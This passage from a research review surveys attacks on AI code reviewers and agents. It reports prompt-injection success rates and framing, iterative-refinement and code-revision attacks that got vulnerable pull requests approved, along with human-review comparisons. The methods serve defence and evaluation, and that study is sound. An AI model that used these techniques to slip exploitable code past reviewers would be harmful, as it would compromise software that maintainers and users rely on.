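| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% / 0.41% | 0.82% / 0.46% | 29.7% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% / 0.18% | 0.54% / 0.25% | 3.70% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% / 0.09% | 2.25% / 1.46% | 0.93% / 0% |

The safeguards for coding and computer use were probes that check incoming material for planted instructions. For the browser, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The rates per attempt look small partly because the attacker had so many tries. Against Opus 4.8 without safeguards, 7 percent of coding attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 23 of the 40 scenarios.

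Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were by far most vulnerable in the browser, while Sonnet 5 did worst at computer use. The gap between settings was wider for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, no coding attack on it succeeded in 200 attempts, but on a graphical interface a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, at least one had succeeded 78.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

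The attacks differed between surfaces, so the results don't by themselves show that some surfaces make a model easier to mislead. In the July tests, Anthropic used an automated attacker trained on earlier models for coding, one optimised directly on the test cases for computer use, and attacks by professional testers for the browser. Changing the attacker can matter more than changing the surface. In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reported results from a stronger coding attacker on the same 40 scenarios. Without probes, the attack success rate rose from 0.3 to 19.5 percent against Sonnet 5 and from 2.7 to 90.9 percent against Opus 5. The Opus 5 figures are harder to interpret, because a separate safety filter passed many of its requests to the older Opus 4.8.

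A shared benchmark reduces this problem. The security company Gray Swan built one from attacks in public competitions, the first of which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. On this benchmark, without protections specific to prompt injection, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 4.1 percent chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 in computer use, 0.3 percent in coding and zero in other tool use, though about half of the coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5 percent within 15 attempts across all surfaces combined, with safeguards on.

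All these surfaces are agent surfaces, so none of the figures compares an agent with a chatbot. OpenAI comes a little closer by separating direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, from indirect ones hidden in material that an agent reads. Direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05 percent of the time and indirect ones 3.77 percent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). For its successor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's figures imply failure rates of 0.01 percent for direct attacks and 0.21 percent for indirect ones. Indirect attacks still succeed more often, but the two kinds of attack differ, so the gap isn't purely an effect of the model's role.

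### What in an agent set-up could change a verdict

An agent usually reads far more text than a chatbot, and strangers may have written much of it. Pan and colleagues tested the effect of length on an internal signal in three small open models. They averaged the model's internal activity over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction", r. For a new input with internal activity h, the refusal score is

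s = h · r / ‖r‖

They then calculated how often a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. For Llama 3.1 8B, the value was 0.927 in a chat and 0.916 when they padded the chat to the length of the agent's input. Length mattered more for Qwen3 8B, where padding produced about 30 percent of the total loss. But the padding consisted of harmless role descriptions, so the test doesn't show what a long text by an attacker would do.

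The same experiment also comes close to testing the stated role alone. Adding a description of the model as an agent raised Llama's value only from 0.927 to 0.933, and the changes for the other two models were equally small. Instructions for using tools then lowered Llama's value to 0.891, and the tool specifications lowered it to 0.740. The format of those specifications mattered more than their content. When Pan and colleagues rewrote them as plain text, the value recovered to 0.885, but when they kept the structured format and replaced meaningful words with nonsense, it recovered only to 0.776. They suggest that training has taught models to associate the format with taking action.

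If they are right, telling a reviewer that it works unattended might affect it less than giving it a structured list of tools. However, the evidence concerns a signal for refusing harmful requests, and rejecting bad code may not depend on that signal.

Another possible explanation is that the web-agent experiment put the harmful request in the system prompt, where a model normally receives its operator's instructions. An autonomous reviewer's system prompt usually holds the project's own instructions, which should help the defender. Gupta and colleagues found that explicit safety reminders in the system prompt cut divergence from 37 to 11 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B, but barely changed it for Mistral 7B. But if a workflow pastes the pull request's title or description in among the project's instructions, the contributor's claims appear to come from the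 operator. Paraphrasing could do similar damage if an agent first summarises the pull request as "removes a duplicate check" and then reviews the code against its own summary, because it would be taking the contributor's claim as a premise.

Working through a task in many steps can hide its purpose, since each step may look harmless by itself. Chiang and colleagues also saw agents refuse a request and later carry it out. Similarly, an AI reviewer might note a missing check, read several more files, and then be persuaded that the check is unnecessary.

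An agent running unattended may also have no user to ask when it is unsure. OpenAI tested models on ambiguous instructions in simulated workplaces, with and without a policy telling them when to pause for the user's approval. The policy reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 percent. For GPT-6 Astra, harmful outcomes fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. The experiment varied the policy rather than the presence of a person, but it suggests that a weaker model's results suffer more when it cannot hand over a doubtful case. A pipeline can partly restore this option by letting the reviewer answer "unclear" and sending those cases to a person.

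Many coding agents now use a second model, instead of the user, to decide whether an action may go ahead. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the automatic checkers in three widely used agents wrongly approved between 54 and 93 percent of actions that went beyond the user's request. For 132 of the 143 actions tested, neither the request nor the tools' output explicitly prohibited the action, so the checker had to infer the limit.

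Those figures have no human baseline, and people can also approve actions carelessly. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61 percent of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. Developers who reported giving their agents more autonomy approved actions this way more often.

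Tools could also make an agent harder to fool than a chat model, though this is still a hypothesis. In the invoice example, an agent can open the login code to see whether login covers the deleted check, which a chat model that sees only the diff cannot do.

An agent might not use the opportunity, however. In Liu and Gao's experiments, deepseek-chat failed to challenge many false assurances that it could refute when asked to check them. An agent with access to the whole project may likewise accept a plausible pull request title without opening the login code. The files it does open may also contain comments that the attacker added in the same pull request. Instructing the agent to verify every safety claim against code that the pull request doesn't change would address both problems, but it would make reviews slower.

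### How far the results apply to framing

The results on harmful requests are weak evidence about framing. In those tests the user wants something harmful, and the model usually has enough information to recognise it. In a framing attack the task is an honest review, which the model has no reason to refuse, and it goes wrong by overlooking a flaw or accepting a false excuse for one. The experiments do show that changing the surrounding software can shift the same model's behaviour by tens of percentage points. A reviewer that resists framing in a chat window therefore needs testing again in the pipeline, since these experiments don't show whether it will do better or worse there.

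*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that refusal scores are a poor measure even of an agent's own safety. Whether an action is harmful depends on the authority that the user granted, which the text in front of the model does not show. Framing creates a similar problem when the truth of a description depends on code outside the diff. Refusing more often would not give the reviewer the missing fact, and might only lead it to reject honest changes.

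Prompt injection is a closer analogy, since a stranger's text reaches the model through material it has to read. But an injection succeeds when the model obeys an order, and a model can learn to ignore orders in a pull request while still considering its factual claims, as a reviewer must. Astra's failure rate of 0.21 percent therefore doesn't measure its resistance to framing. The figures with safeguards apply even less, because Anthropic's probes look for text that resembles an instruction.

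The permission checkers do a job more like a reviewer's, because they have to decide whether a plausible action is acceptable. They often approved the wrong actions even when no attacker was trying to mislead them. A framed description may also state that a security team has already approved the change, so it matters how readily a model believes claims of authority. In its September audit, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5 did. The audit did not compare roles, so it doesn't show whether either model would be more credulous in a pipeline than in a chat.

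## Autonomous reviewers under attack: one attempt and many

Several research teams have attacked AI reviewers that search a project's files and reach a verdict without human involvement. The attacks' success rates range from about 1 percent to 100 percent, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets, what the attacker may change between attempts, and which model does the reviewing. The experiments measure how well autonomous reviewers resist attack, but none includes a version in which a person makes the decision, so they don't measure the effect of removing the person.

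### One attempt, fifteen stories

SEVRA-Bench (Melo et al., June 2026) tests one-shot attacks. The researchers undid the repairs of 150 flaws. Two language models then wrote a title and description for each flaw under each of 15 stories, which made 2,250 harmful pull requests. One story presents the change as tidying up, another as a fix for a bug users have noticed, and another as routine work to carry out a decision the team approved earlier. The reviewers could read any file, search the code and look at other recent pull requests. Approving a change also merged it.

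To focus on difficult cases, the team first ran two cheap reviewers, based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 nano, and discarded every pull request that both rejected. This left 1,062 pull requests, 47 percent of the original set, that at least one of the two had approved. All the published rejection rates are for these harder cases, so a reviewer would probably score better on the full set.

Claims that could not be checked against the diff were the most effective at misleading reviewers. When the description cited an earlier approval or a need to stay compatible with other software, the weaker reviewers rejected fewer than 35 percent of the harmful changes. They rejected more than half when the description presented the change as a security improvement, which is hard to believe when the diff visibly removes a protection. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM-5 rejected about 70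 percent or more with every framing.

The filter makes the stories harder to compare, because it kept more pull requests in the test for persuasive stories than for unpersuasive ones. Comparing reviews of the same diff under different stories avoids this problem. GLM-5 did worst when the description cited an earlier approval. When the changes it had let through with that story came with other stories, it rejected more than 80 percent of them. Some of these reversals are due to chance, since the team ran each review only once, but the wording clearly mattered.

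Emotional pressure had less predictable effects. When descriptions mentioned customers suffering through an outage, Grok Code Fast's rejection rate fell to 10 percent, while DeepSeek V4-Flash reasoned longer in response to the urgency and rejected 80 percent.

The two strongest reviewers resisted in different ways. GPT-5.5 used its tools heavily and rejected many changes because the description did not match the code, but it called the submission malicious in fewer than 1 percent of its reviews. Opus 4.7 described the pull request as deceptive in about a quarter of its reviews. This difference could matter when an attacker can try again, because a maintainer who reads that a submission looks like an attack has a reason to block the account. If the review only lists ordinary objections, the attacker can address them and resubmit.

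Three features of the design limit how well the rejection rates apply to real projects. The prompt told the model only that it was a code reviewer and should review the pull request, without mentioning security, while a deployed prompt such as xbmc's explicitly asks for security vulnerabilities. The team also compressed the project's history so that the reviewer could not look up the repair. Both choices make the reviewer's task harder than it would be at xbmc. But the test contains no harmless changes, so an overcautious reviewer looks better than it would in practice.

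A rejection also does not always mean that the reviewer understood the danger. For use-after-free flaws, in which a program uses memory it has already released, only 30 percent of Opus 4.7's reviews and 20 percent of GPT-5.5's gave the security problem as the reason. The scoring was strict, however, and reviewers often received no credit for correctly describing a memory error because they did not explain how an attacker could exploit it.

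### A cover story around real work

A more patient attacker can spread a harmful change over several pull requests. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built 208 attacks on ten projects, checked each with a working exploit, and split each one into two to eight pull requests that were harmless on their own. They tested three review products, each with two models.

Splitting an attack across several pull requests did not help the attacker. Detection stayed the same for one combination of product and model and rose by 1 to 5 percentage points for the other five, perhaps because the reviewer had more chances to notice something. Detection fell by 10 to 18 points when the researchers merged each harmful piece with a genuine improvement and wrote one description that plausibly covered both. This version also added code, so the description may not account for the whole drop. But in one case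 the reviewer had clearly seen the relevant code, because it correctly described two changes that weakened a login feature. It took them for a deliberate compromise between security and convenience and reported no problem.

The study's comparison of products is also fairer than most, because all three ran with Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the share of attacks detected.

| Product, all with Claude Haiku 4.5 | Split attack | Split attack with cover story | Drop |
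|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 71% | 58% | 13 points |
| Copilot code review | 62% | 51% | 11 points |
| OpenCodeReview | 60% | 46% | 14 points |

The choice of product changed detection about as much as the cover story did, but the cover story lowered detection by a similar amount in each product. In the comparison by Mitropoulos and colleagues, Copilot was the interactive assistant, and attacks succeeded in 35 percent of cases against it and 88 percent against Claude Code. But when both products ran the same model and nobody read their answers, Copilot did slightly worse than Claude Code. So the original gap probably doesn't come from Copilot's software being more resistant to attack.

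### Thirty-three old flaws and up to ten rewrites

Alexopoulos and colleagues gave the attacker more attempts. They chose 20 open-source projects that already used an AI reviewer, half with Claude Code and half with CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. They wrote pull requests that reintroduced 33 catalogued vulnerabilities. Claude Code ran in an isolated container with each project's review prompt. It could read files and search the project's history and the web, but the researchers refused its requests to run code. CodeRabbit reviewed private copies of the projects. Two researchers sorted the reviews into approvals, rejections and unclear cases, and used the harsher label when they disagreed.

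When the description only named the changed files, Claude Code approved 1 of 17 changes and CodeRabbit approved 3 of 16. The flaw that Claude Code let through affects only a configuration that the software's developers don't recommend, and CodeRabbit's three approvals came from a bug in its pipeline. When the researchers emulated a fix for that bug, CodeRabbit rejected all three changes in every rerun. Both reviewers were therefore very good at recognising these flaws when the description didn't argue for the change, although the team did not check how often they would reject harmless changes.

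The first attack used fixed templates that claimed authority, asserted that the code was correct, or misstated its purpose. In 264 tests, the templates turned only one rejection into an approval, and CodeRabbit rejected that pull request in all five reruns. Some templates backfired. Without framing, Claude Code approved only one change, and it rejected that change when the description claimed to add a protection that the code was removing.

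This seems to conflict with SEVRA-Bench, where false claims of earlier approval worked well. But in that benchmark, a language model had tailored each story to its diff, and most of the failures came from weaker reviewers. Those reviewers also weren't told to look for security problems and had no history in which to find the original fix.

In the second attack, a language model wrote a description with arguments specific to the change. If the reviewer rejected it, the model read the review and rewrote the description, up to ten times. The harmful change stayed the same. The table shows the total number of vulnerabilities the reviewer had approved by the end of each stage.

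| Stage | Claude Code, 17 cases | CodeRabbit, 16 cases |
|---|---|---|
| No framing | 1 | 3 |
| Tailored first draft | 8 | 7 |
| Up to two refinements | 13 | 10 |
| Up to ten refinements | 17 | 15 |

Claude Code had approved every change by the fourth refinement. Each round cost the attacker less than $2. CodeRabbit's one lasting rejection involved a function call that is dangerous in almost any context, and it flagged that call in every round whatever the description said. Such a crude check can annoy honest developers, but an attacker can't get around it by rewording the description.

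One description offered a formal proof that bypassing a project's access controls was impossible, although the change removed the check that the proof relied on. Claude Code gave the change ten out of ten for security. When the researchers redacted all the metadata, both reviewers' results returned to what they had been without framing, which confirms that the metadata text had caused the approvals.

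A reviewer that approves a pull request once may not approve it again. When the team had each successful pull request reviewed five more times, Claude Code approved it in 76 percent of those reviews and CodeRabbit in 66 percent. A real attacker who rehearsed on a private copy and submitted the finished version once could therefore expect to get past Claude Code about 76 percent of the time and CodeRabbit about 62 percent. The CodeRabbit estimate is below 66 percent because one of the 16 attacks never produced a version to submit. Both estimates assume that the project's live reviewer behaves like the copy.

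### Luck and learning

A reviewer whose verdicts vary will sometimes approve a bad change by chance, so an attacker who keeps trying may succeed without learning anything. With independent attempts, each approved with probability p, the chance of at least one approval in k attempts is again

1 − (1 − p)^k

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. To find out how much luck could explain, Alexopoulos and colleagues ran two further experiments. In the first, they resubmitted every rejected pull request without framing ten times, unchanged. Claude Code approved 7 of 160 submissions, so p is about 0.044. The formula then gives

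1 − (1 − 0.044)^10 ≈ 0.36

This predicts that about 36 percent of the 16 changes, or roughly six, would get through at least once in ten tries, but only two did.

In the second experiment, the attacking model wrote ten new descriptions for each of the nine changes without seeing any feedback. Claude Code approved 13 of the 90 descriptions, or 14 percent. The formula predicts that about seven of the nine changes (79 percent) would pass at least once, but only four did. The next table adds the results for CodeRabbit.

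| Test, ten attempts per case | Approved reviews | Predicted share of cases | Actual share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, same text resubmitted | 7 of 160 | 36% | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| CodeRabbit, same text resubmitted | 11 of 130 | 59% | 2 of 13 (15%) |
| Claude Code, fresh drafts | 13 of 90 | 79% | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| CodeRabbit, fresh drafts | 3 of 80 | 32% | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The prediction is far too high in three of the four rows because the cases differ in difficulty. All seven of Claude Code's approvals in the first row fell on the same two changes, which it approved about a third of the time. It rejected the other 14 in every run, and more attempts would have helped little with those. The formula is correct for a single case, but it goes wrong when p is an average over cases that differ. If case i has its own probability pᵢ and there are n cases, the expected share that succeeds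 at least once is

1 − (1/n) Σ (1 − pᵢ)^k

The true success rate after k attempts is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average probability, and the two are equal only if all the cases are equally hard or k is 1. For example, suppose the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average is then 0.5, and the simple formula gives 99.9 percent success after ten attempts. The true rate is 10/11, or 91 percent, because attempts on the hardest cases keep failing.

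The same pattern appears well outside code review. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied language models making repeated attempts at mathematics problems, and attackers making repeated attempts to talk models out of their safety rules. Each single problem or request followed the simple formula, so its failure rate shrank exponentially. But the average success rate over the whole set usually followed

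−log(average success after k attempts) ≈ a · k^(−b)

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. Once success is common, the left side is close to the share of cases that still fail, and that share falls much more slowly than an exponential. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that this happens when enough cases have success probabilities very close to zero. One model, Llama 3 8B, gave way on every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts. It had no such group of stubborn cases, and its average success rate rose faster than the power law.

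An attacker who only resubmits will therefore soon run out of easy cases, but one who learns from rejections can raise the chance of approval. Refinement got all nine difficult changes past Claude Code in at most four rewrites, while ten fresh drafts per change got only four of the nine through. Approvals of the refined versions were also more stable. None of the approved fresh drafts passed all five repeat reviews, and the best passed three.

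The comparison somewhat favours refinement, because the researchers chose these nine cases after refinement had succeeded on them. For CodeRabbit, this selection excluded the one case on which refinement failed. For Claude Code it excluded nothing, since refinement had succeeded on every change whose first draft failed. But the nine cases are harder than average, because they exclude the eight changes that passed on the first draft. The 14 percent approval rate for fresh drafts therefore underestimates how often a tailored description works in general. The researchers also ran refinement only once per case, so a repeat might not succeed on all nine.

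### Repairing what the reviewer complained about

In October 2026, Gong and colleagues tested attackers that change the code instead of defending it, fixing the reported problem but leaving the vulnerability exploitable by another route. In one example, a reviewer objected that a package for serving files let users reach files outside the permitted folder. The attacker added the missing check. The reviewer ran its own tests, confirmed that the reported route was closed and approved the change, although another route to the same files was still open.

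This works partly because reviewers often block a harmful change for the wrong reason. In one case from *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, a reviewer objected to the display of secret data but didn't notice that an ownership check was missing. Even an honest developer who fixed every problem raised in such a review could leave the dangerous flaw in place.

Gong and colleagues used 159 disclosed vulnerabilities from 132 projects, each with a program that demonstrates the attack. The attacker was Claude Sonnet 5, and the reviewer was either Sonnet 5 running in Claude Code or GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The attacker had at most five reviews per vulnerability. An attack counted as successful only if the reviewer approved the code and a separate check showed that the approved code was still exploitable. The separate check excluded cases where the attacker had accidentally repaired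 the flaw.

The team compared code revision with three attacks from earlier studies, adapted to the same limit.

| Attack | What changes between attempts | Sonnet 5 reviewer | GPT-5.5 reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code revision | Code | 33 (20.8%) | 25 (15.7%) |
| Refinement, after Alexopoulos and colleagues | Title and description | 13 (8.2%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| Separate one-shot stories, after Melo and colleagues | Description, without using feedback | 7 (4.4%) | 2 (1.3%) |
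| Refined false comments, after Wu and Nita-Rotaru | Code comments | 2 (1.3%) | 2 (1.3%) |

Against Sonnet 5, code revision succeeded on 6.3 percent of the vulnerabilities in the first round and 20.8 percent by the fifth. Of its 33 successes, 27 were on vulnerabilities where all the text-based attacks failed, and those attacks succeeded on 12 where code revision failed. An attacker who tried all four methods would have got 45 of the 159 vulnerabilities approved, or 28 percent, though with up to 20 reviews for each.

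The researchers then limited what the attacker could learn. Attackers who received only the verdict succeeded on 19 vulnerabilities (11.9 percent), those who also learned the location of the problem succeeded on 25 (15.7 percent), and those who received the full explanation succeeded on 33 (20.8 percent). The increase from each level to the next was not statistically significant, but the increase from the verdict alone to the full explanation was, with 14 successes gained and none lost. Withholding explanations would therefore make attacks less likely to succeed but would not prevent them all, and honest contributors would lose guidance too. Gong and colleagues suggest giving full explanations for ordinary problems and withholding the details once a security problem appears.

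Persuasion became much more effective when the attacker could combine it with code changes. The attacker succeeded 33 times when it could change only the code. This rose to 41 when it could also edit the title and description, and to 36 when it could instead reply to the reviewer, but neither increase was significant. When it could do all three, it succeeded on 70 of the 159 vulnerabilities, or 44 percent. In one of these cases, the attacker repaired part of the problem and wrote that the repair also protected the rest. The reviewer accepted this false claim without tracing the code far enough to check it. It had found the unprotected part when the attacker could change only the code.

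A framing attack may thus be most dangerous when much of its description is true. An attacker who leaves the code unchanged has to explain away an objection the reviewer has already made. If the attacker has fixed something, the reviewer can confirm the fix and may then trust the rest of the description.

These results are less stable than they appear from the totals. An attacker with all three channels can do everything a code-only attacker can, yet attackers with all three failed on 13 of the 33 vulnerabilities where code revision alone had succeeded. Those who could add replies failed on 16 of those 33. The extra options may have distracted the attacking model in some cases, but much of the variation is probably chance, since the team ran each attack only once.

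That turnover also weakens the evidence for the defences that the team tried on the 33 successful attacks. Telling the reviewer to check whether the change removed the root cause stopped 23 of them. Rechecking the whole diff in every round stopped 22, adding a static analyser stopped 20, and replacing Sonnet 5 with the newer Claude Fable 5.1 stopped 18. But 9 to 16 of the same attacks failed against the ordinary reviewer when the attacker had more freedom, so simply repeating the original experiment would probably have stopped some too. The true benefit of each defence is therefore probably smaller than its count. With each defence, the reviewer still approved all 33 genuine repairs.

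Running a real exploit gave the best protection, stopping 29 attacks. This defence is idealised because the reviewer received an exploit for the exact vulnerability, and a project would not normally have one for a flaw it doesn't know about. It would have one for a reintroduced vulnerability if the developers who first fixed it kept a test for it.

### Why rewording worked in one study and failed in the other

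Refining the text alone succeeded against Claude Code in all 17 cases in the earlier study, but in 13 of 159 cases in the later one. The number of attempts can't explain this gap, because all 17 earlier successes came within five reviews (the first draft and four rewrites), the same limit as in the later study. The requirement for a working exploit can't explain it either, because changing the text doesn't change the vulnerable code.

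One plausible reason is the reviewers' memory. In the earlier study, each version reached the reviewer as a new pull request, with no trace of the rejected ones. In the later study, the attacker revised a single pull request, and the reviewer could read its earlier reviews. Its prompt also included an instruction to check that previous concerns had been resolved, and a new description with unchanged code would fail that check.

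Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. Gong and colleagues submitted the stories from SEVRA-Bench as separate pull requests, so the reviewer had no past rejections to consult. Five such attempts succeeded on only 4.4 percent of the vulnerabilities against Sonnet 5, whereas a single tailored draft had succeeded in 8 of 17 cases in the earlier study. The later reviewers were evidently harder to persuade even when they hadn't seen earlier attempts.

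Better models probably account for part of this. The earlier pipelines used Claude models of the 4.5 generation, and the later tests used Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Under the same conditions, text refinement succeeded on 13 vulnerabilities against Sonnet 5 and 2 against GPT-5.5, so the choice of model matters. The later reviewers could also run code, so they could check a claim in a description that an attack was impossible by trying the attack, without having to judge how convincing the argument sounded.

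The text attacks also differed. In the earlier study, the attacker could use the commit message and code comments as well as the description, and CodeRabbit in particular was sensitive to them. The later attack changed only the title and description. The later reviewers also shared one detailed prompt that required them to inspect every changed part, while the earlier ones used whatever prompts the projects had written. No experiment changed these factors one at a time, so we cannot tell how much each contributed.

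The success rate of Wu and Nita-Rotaru's false comments fell even further, from more than 90 percent to 1.3 percent. The attacker now had five attempts instead of up to 60 and faced a stronger reviewer that could explore the project and run its code.

The near-total success in the earlier study therefore depended heavily on how the reviewer was set up. All of these reviewers were autonomous, but their resistance to rewording ranged from almost none to almost complete. A project could apparently make its reviewer much harder to persuade by letting it test claims and remember past rejections, without bringing a person back in. This approach has limits, since the same capable reviewers still approved an exploitable change in about one in five or six of the code-revision cases.

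### Rehearsing against an assistant

Alexopoulos and colleagues treat rehearsal on a private copy as an advantage for attackers facing automated review, but an attacker can also practise on many interactive assistants. Anyone with access to Copilot can request reviews of pull requests in a private project, and Wang and colleagues ran Copilot's code review on hundreds of reconstructed changes. An attacker can rehearse against a chat assistant just by pasting in the diff and the description and asking whether the change is safe.

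The rehearsal is likely to be less accurate for an assistant, however. A pipeline's standing prompt is often public, but an attacker targeting an assistant has to guess what the maintainer will ask, which model will answer and what else the conversation will contain. A description refined against the question "Is this change safe?" may fail when the maintainer asks what an attacker could do with the new code. A follow-up question could also expose a misleading argument that the assistant accepted in its first answer.

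The attacker also cannot test an attack on the maintainer beforehand, and text refined to satisfy a model may make a person suspicious. In an unattended pipeline that merges approved changes, the model's verdict is final, so the attacker can test the attack against the whole decision process in advance.

Attackers can therefore try repeatedly in both settings, but this probably helps them more against a pipeline. None of these studies measured how much more. An inexpensive test would be to ask the same models about the 32 pull requests that Claude Code and CodeRabbit approved in the earlier study, varying the wording as maintainers do. If approvals stayed near the 76 and 66 percent seen in the repeat reviews, the fixed prompt would give attackers little extra help.

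## How much a human second look catches

A person who checks an AI reviewer's approvals helps only by noticing what the AI missed. Mitropoulos and colleagues expected people to find their framed pull requests suspicious but did not test this. Other researchers have measured how often people find planted vulnerabilities, and a few have studied how labels and AI comments influence human reviewers.

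### Planted vulnerabilities in ordinary reviews

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about security. In one version of the code, user input went straight into a database query, the textbook form of SQL injection. In the other, the program accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which a user could profit from.

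Of the 80 people who received the SQL injection, 52 (65 percent) found it, compared with 14 of the 66 (21 percent) who received the other flaw. Both flaws come from a missing check on input, so the gap probably reflects how familiar each pattern looks. Several people who found the SQL injection said it was common and easy to notice.

The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying which, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and another 7 found the negative number. Even so, 19 percent of the SQL injection group and 68 percent of the negative number group never found their flaw.

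Even if framed pull requests make people suspicious, as one might expect, this result suggests that they may still miss an unfamiliar flaw. A maintainer who distrusts an oddly insistent description is in much the same position as the participants after the warning. But unlike the participants, the maintainer can reject the pull request without finding a flaw.

What reviewers think they are looking for strongly affects what they catch. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) gave 150 people a 160-line Java change for registering users on a website. The code wrote the user's unencrypted password to a log file when a database error occurred. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an algorithm experts have long considered broken. The researchers varied only the instructions.

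| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist written for this change | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

With both flaws pooled, people's detection rate was 12 percent without the security instruction and 54 percent with it. The eightfold increase reported in the paper is in the odds of detection. The checklists made no significant difference, even when they contained only items relevant to the change.

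A maintainer who skims an AI-approved pull request to see whether it suits the project may therefore catch very few vulnerabilities, while the same person might catch half of them if asked to check security. An AI reviewer could push people towards skimming. One participant who missed the MD5 flaw explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment", and an AI reviewer with a security prompt looks like one.

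These detection rates could underestimate how often reviewers would catch reintroduced vulnerabilities. The participants were volunteers reading unfamiliar code, whereas a maintainer may remember the original repair. Undoing a repair also often shows up in the diff as a deleted check, which is probably easier to notice than a check that was never written. But the rates could also be too high, because both teams excluded participants who put in little effort, and no description in either study tried to explain the flaw away.

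### Labels, reputations and trust

People respond to the information that accompanies a piece of code, but the experimental evidence that it changes their decisions is weak. In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed six Java bug fixes while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers labelled each fix as high or low priority and described its author as either a senior developer charging $100 an hour or a developer charging $40.

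The students put more visual effort into fixes labeled high-priority and rated them as better code, even though the researchers had controlled for quality. The author's labeled seniority changed how the students distributed their attention. Neither label significantly changed whether the students accepted a fix, and they did not report being influenced by either.

With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on acceptance. The paper's account of its methods is also inconsistent, since one passage describes a different task in which people fixed bugs with help from a colleague or Copilot. Labels like these resemble the fixed templates that failed against Claude Code and CodeRabbit. Yabesi and colleagues did not test the kind of attack that succeeded, a detailed argument tailored to the change.

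A well-known test in 2020 came closer to that kind of attack. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota sent a handful of patches to Linux kernel maintainers under false names. They called these "hypocrite commits" because each was meant to fix a small problem while introducing a more serious one. The description of such a patch can be mostly true, as in the most successful attacks of Gong and colleagues.

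Mitropoulos and colleagues write that the patches partly got past the kernel's review, but the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which examined the submissions in 2021, concluded that the maintainers had caught or ignored all the harmful ones. Ignoring a patch prevents damage without detecting its flaw. The episode involved too few patches to provide a detection rate, and it is weaker evidence that framing works on people than its reputation suggests.

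The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include, shows more clearly how trust can make human review fail. Over about two years, someone using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions to the project and became one of its maintainers, while other accounts pressed the original maintainer to accept more help. In early 2024, Jia Tan published two releases containing the backdoor. Part of it was hidden in files that looked like test data, and the code that activated it appeared only in the release archives, not in the project's shared source code.

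A second look at each pull request would probably not have been enough, because the attacker could publish releases and had put a crucial piece of the backdoor where pull request reviewers would not see it. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks after the first affected release while investigating why remote logins had become slightly slower, not while reviewing code. Having people involved made it possible to notice that something was wrong, but it also meant the attacker had someone to win over.

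### Reviewing code after the AI has commented on it

A second look differs from an ordinary review because the person already knows the AI's opinion. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how an AI review affects what people find. They planted 48 quality problems in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by ChatGPT, using GPT-4, in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem and that the researchers presented as automatically generated.

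Developers who worked alone found a median of 50 percent of the planted problems. Those who started from ChatGPT's review also found a median of 50 percent, even though ChatGPT's reviews had already pointed out 42 percent of the problems on average. These developers kept 89 percent of the issues ChatGPT raised, but added few of the planted problems it had missed. They also concentrated on the lines it had mentioned, commenting on 371 different lines across all their reviews, compared with 484 for developers working alone.

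These figures allow a rough estimate of how well a person covers for the AI's mistakes. If the developers kept nearly all of the 42 percent, they contributed about 8 percentage points themselves. ChatGPT had missed 58 percent, so they found roughly one in seven of the problems that it missed:

(50 − 42) / (100 − 42) ≈ 0.14

The estimate is crude because it subtracts an average from a median, and it doesn't explain why the share was so low. The AI's comments may have drawn attention away from the rest of the code, or the problems that ChatGPT missed may have been hard for people too. In either case, a person taking a second look catches fewer of the AI's misses than their record as a solo reviewer would suggest.

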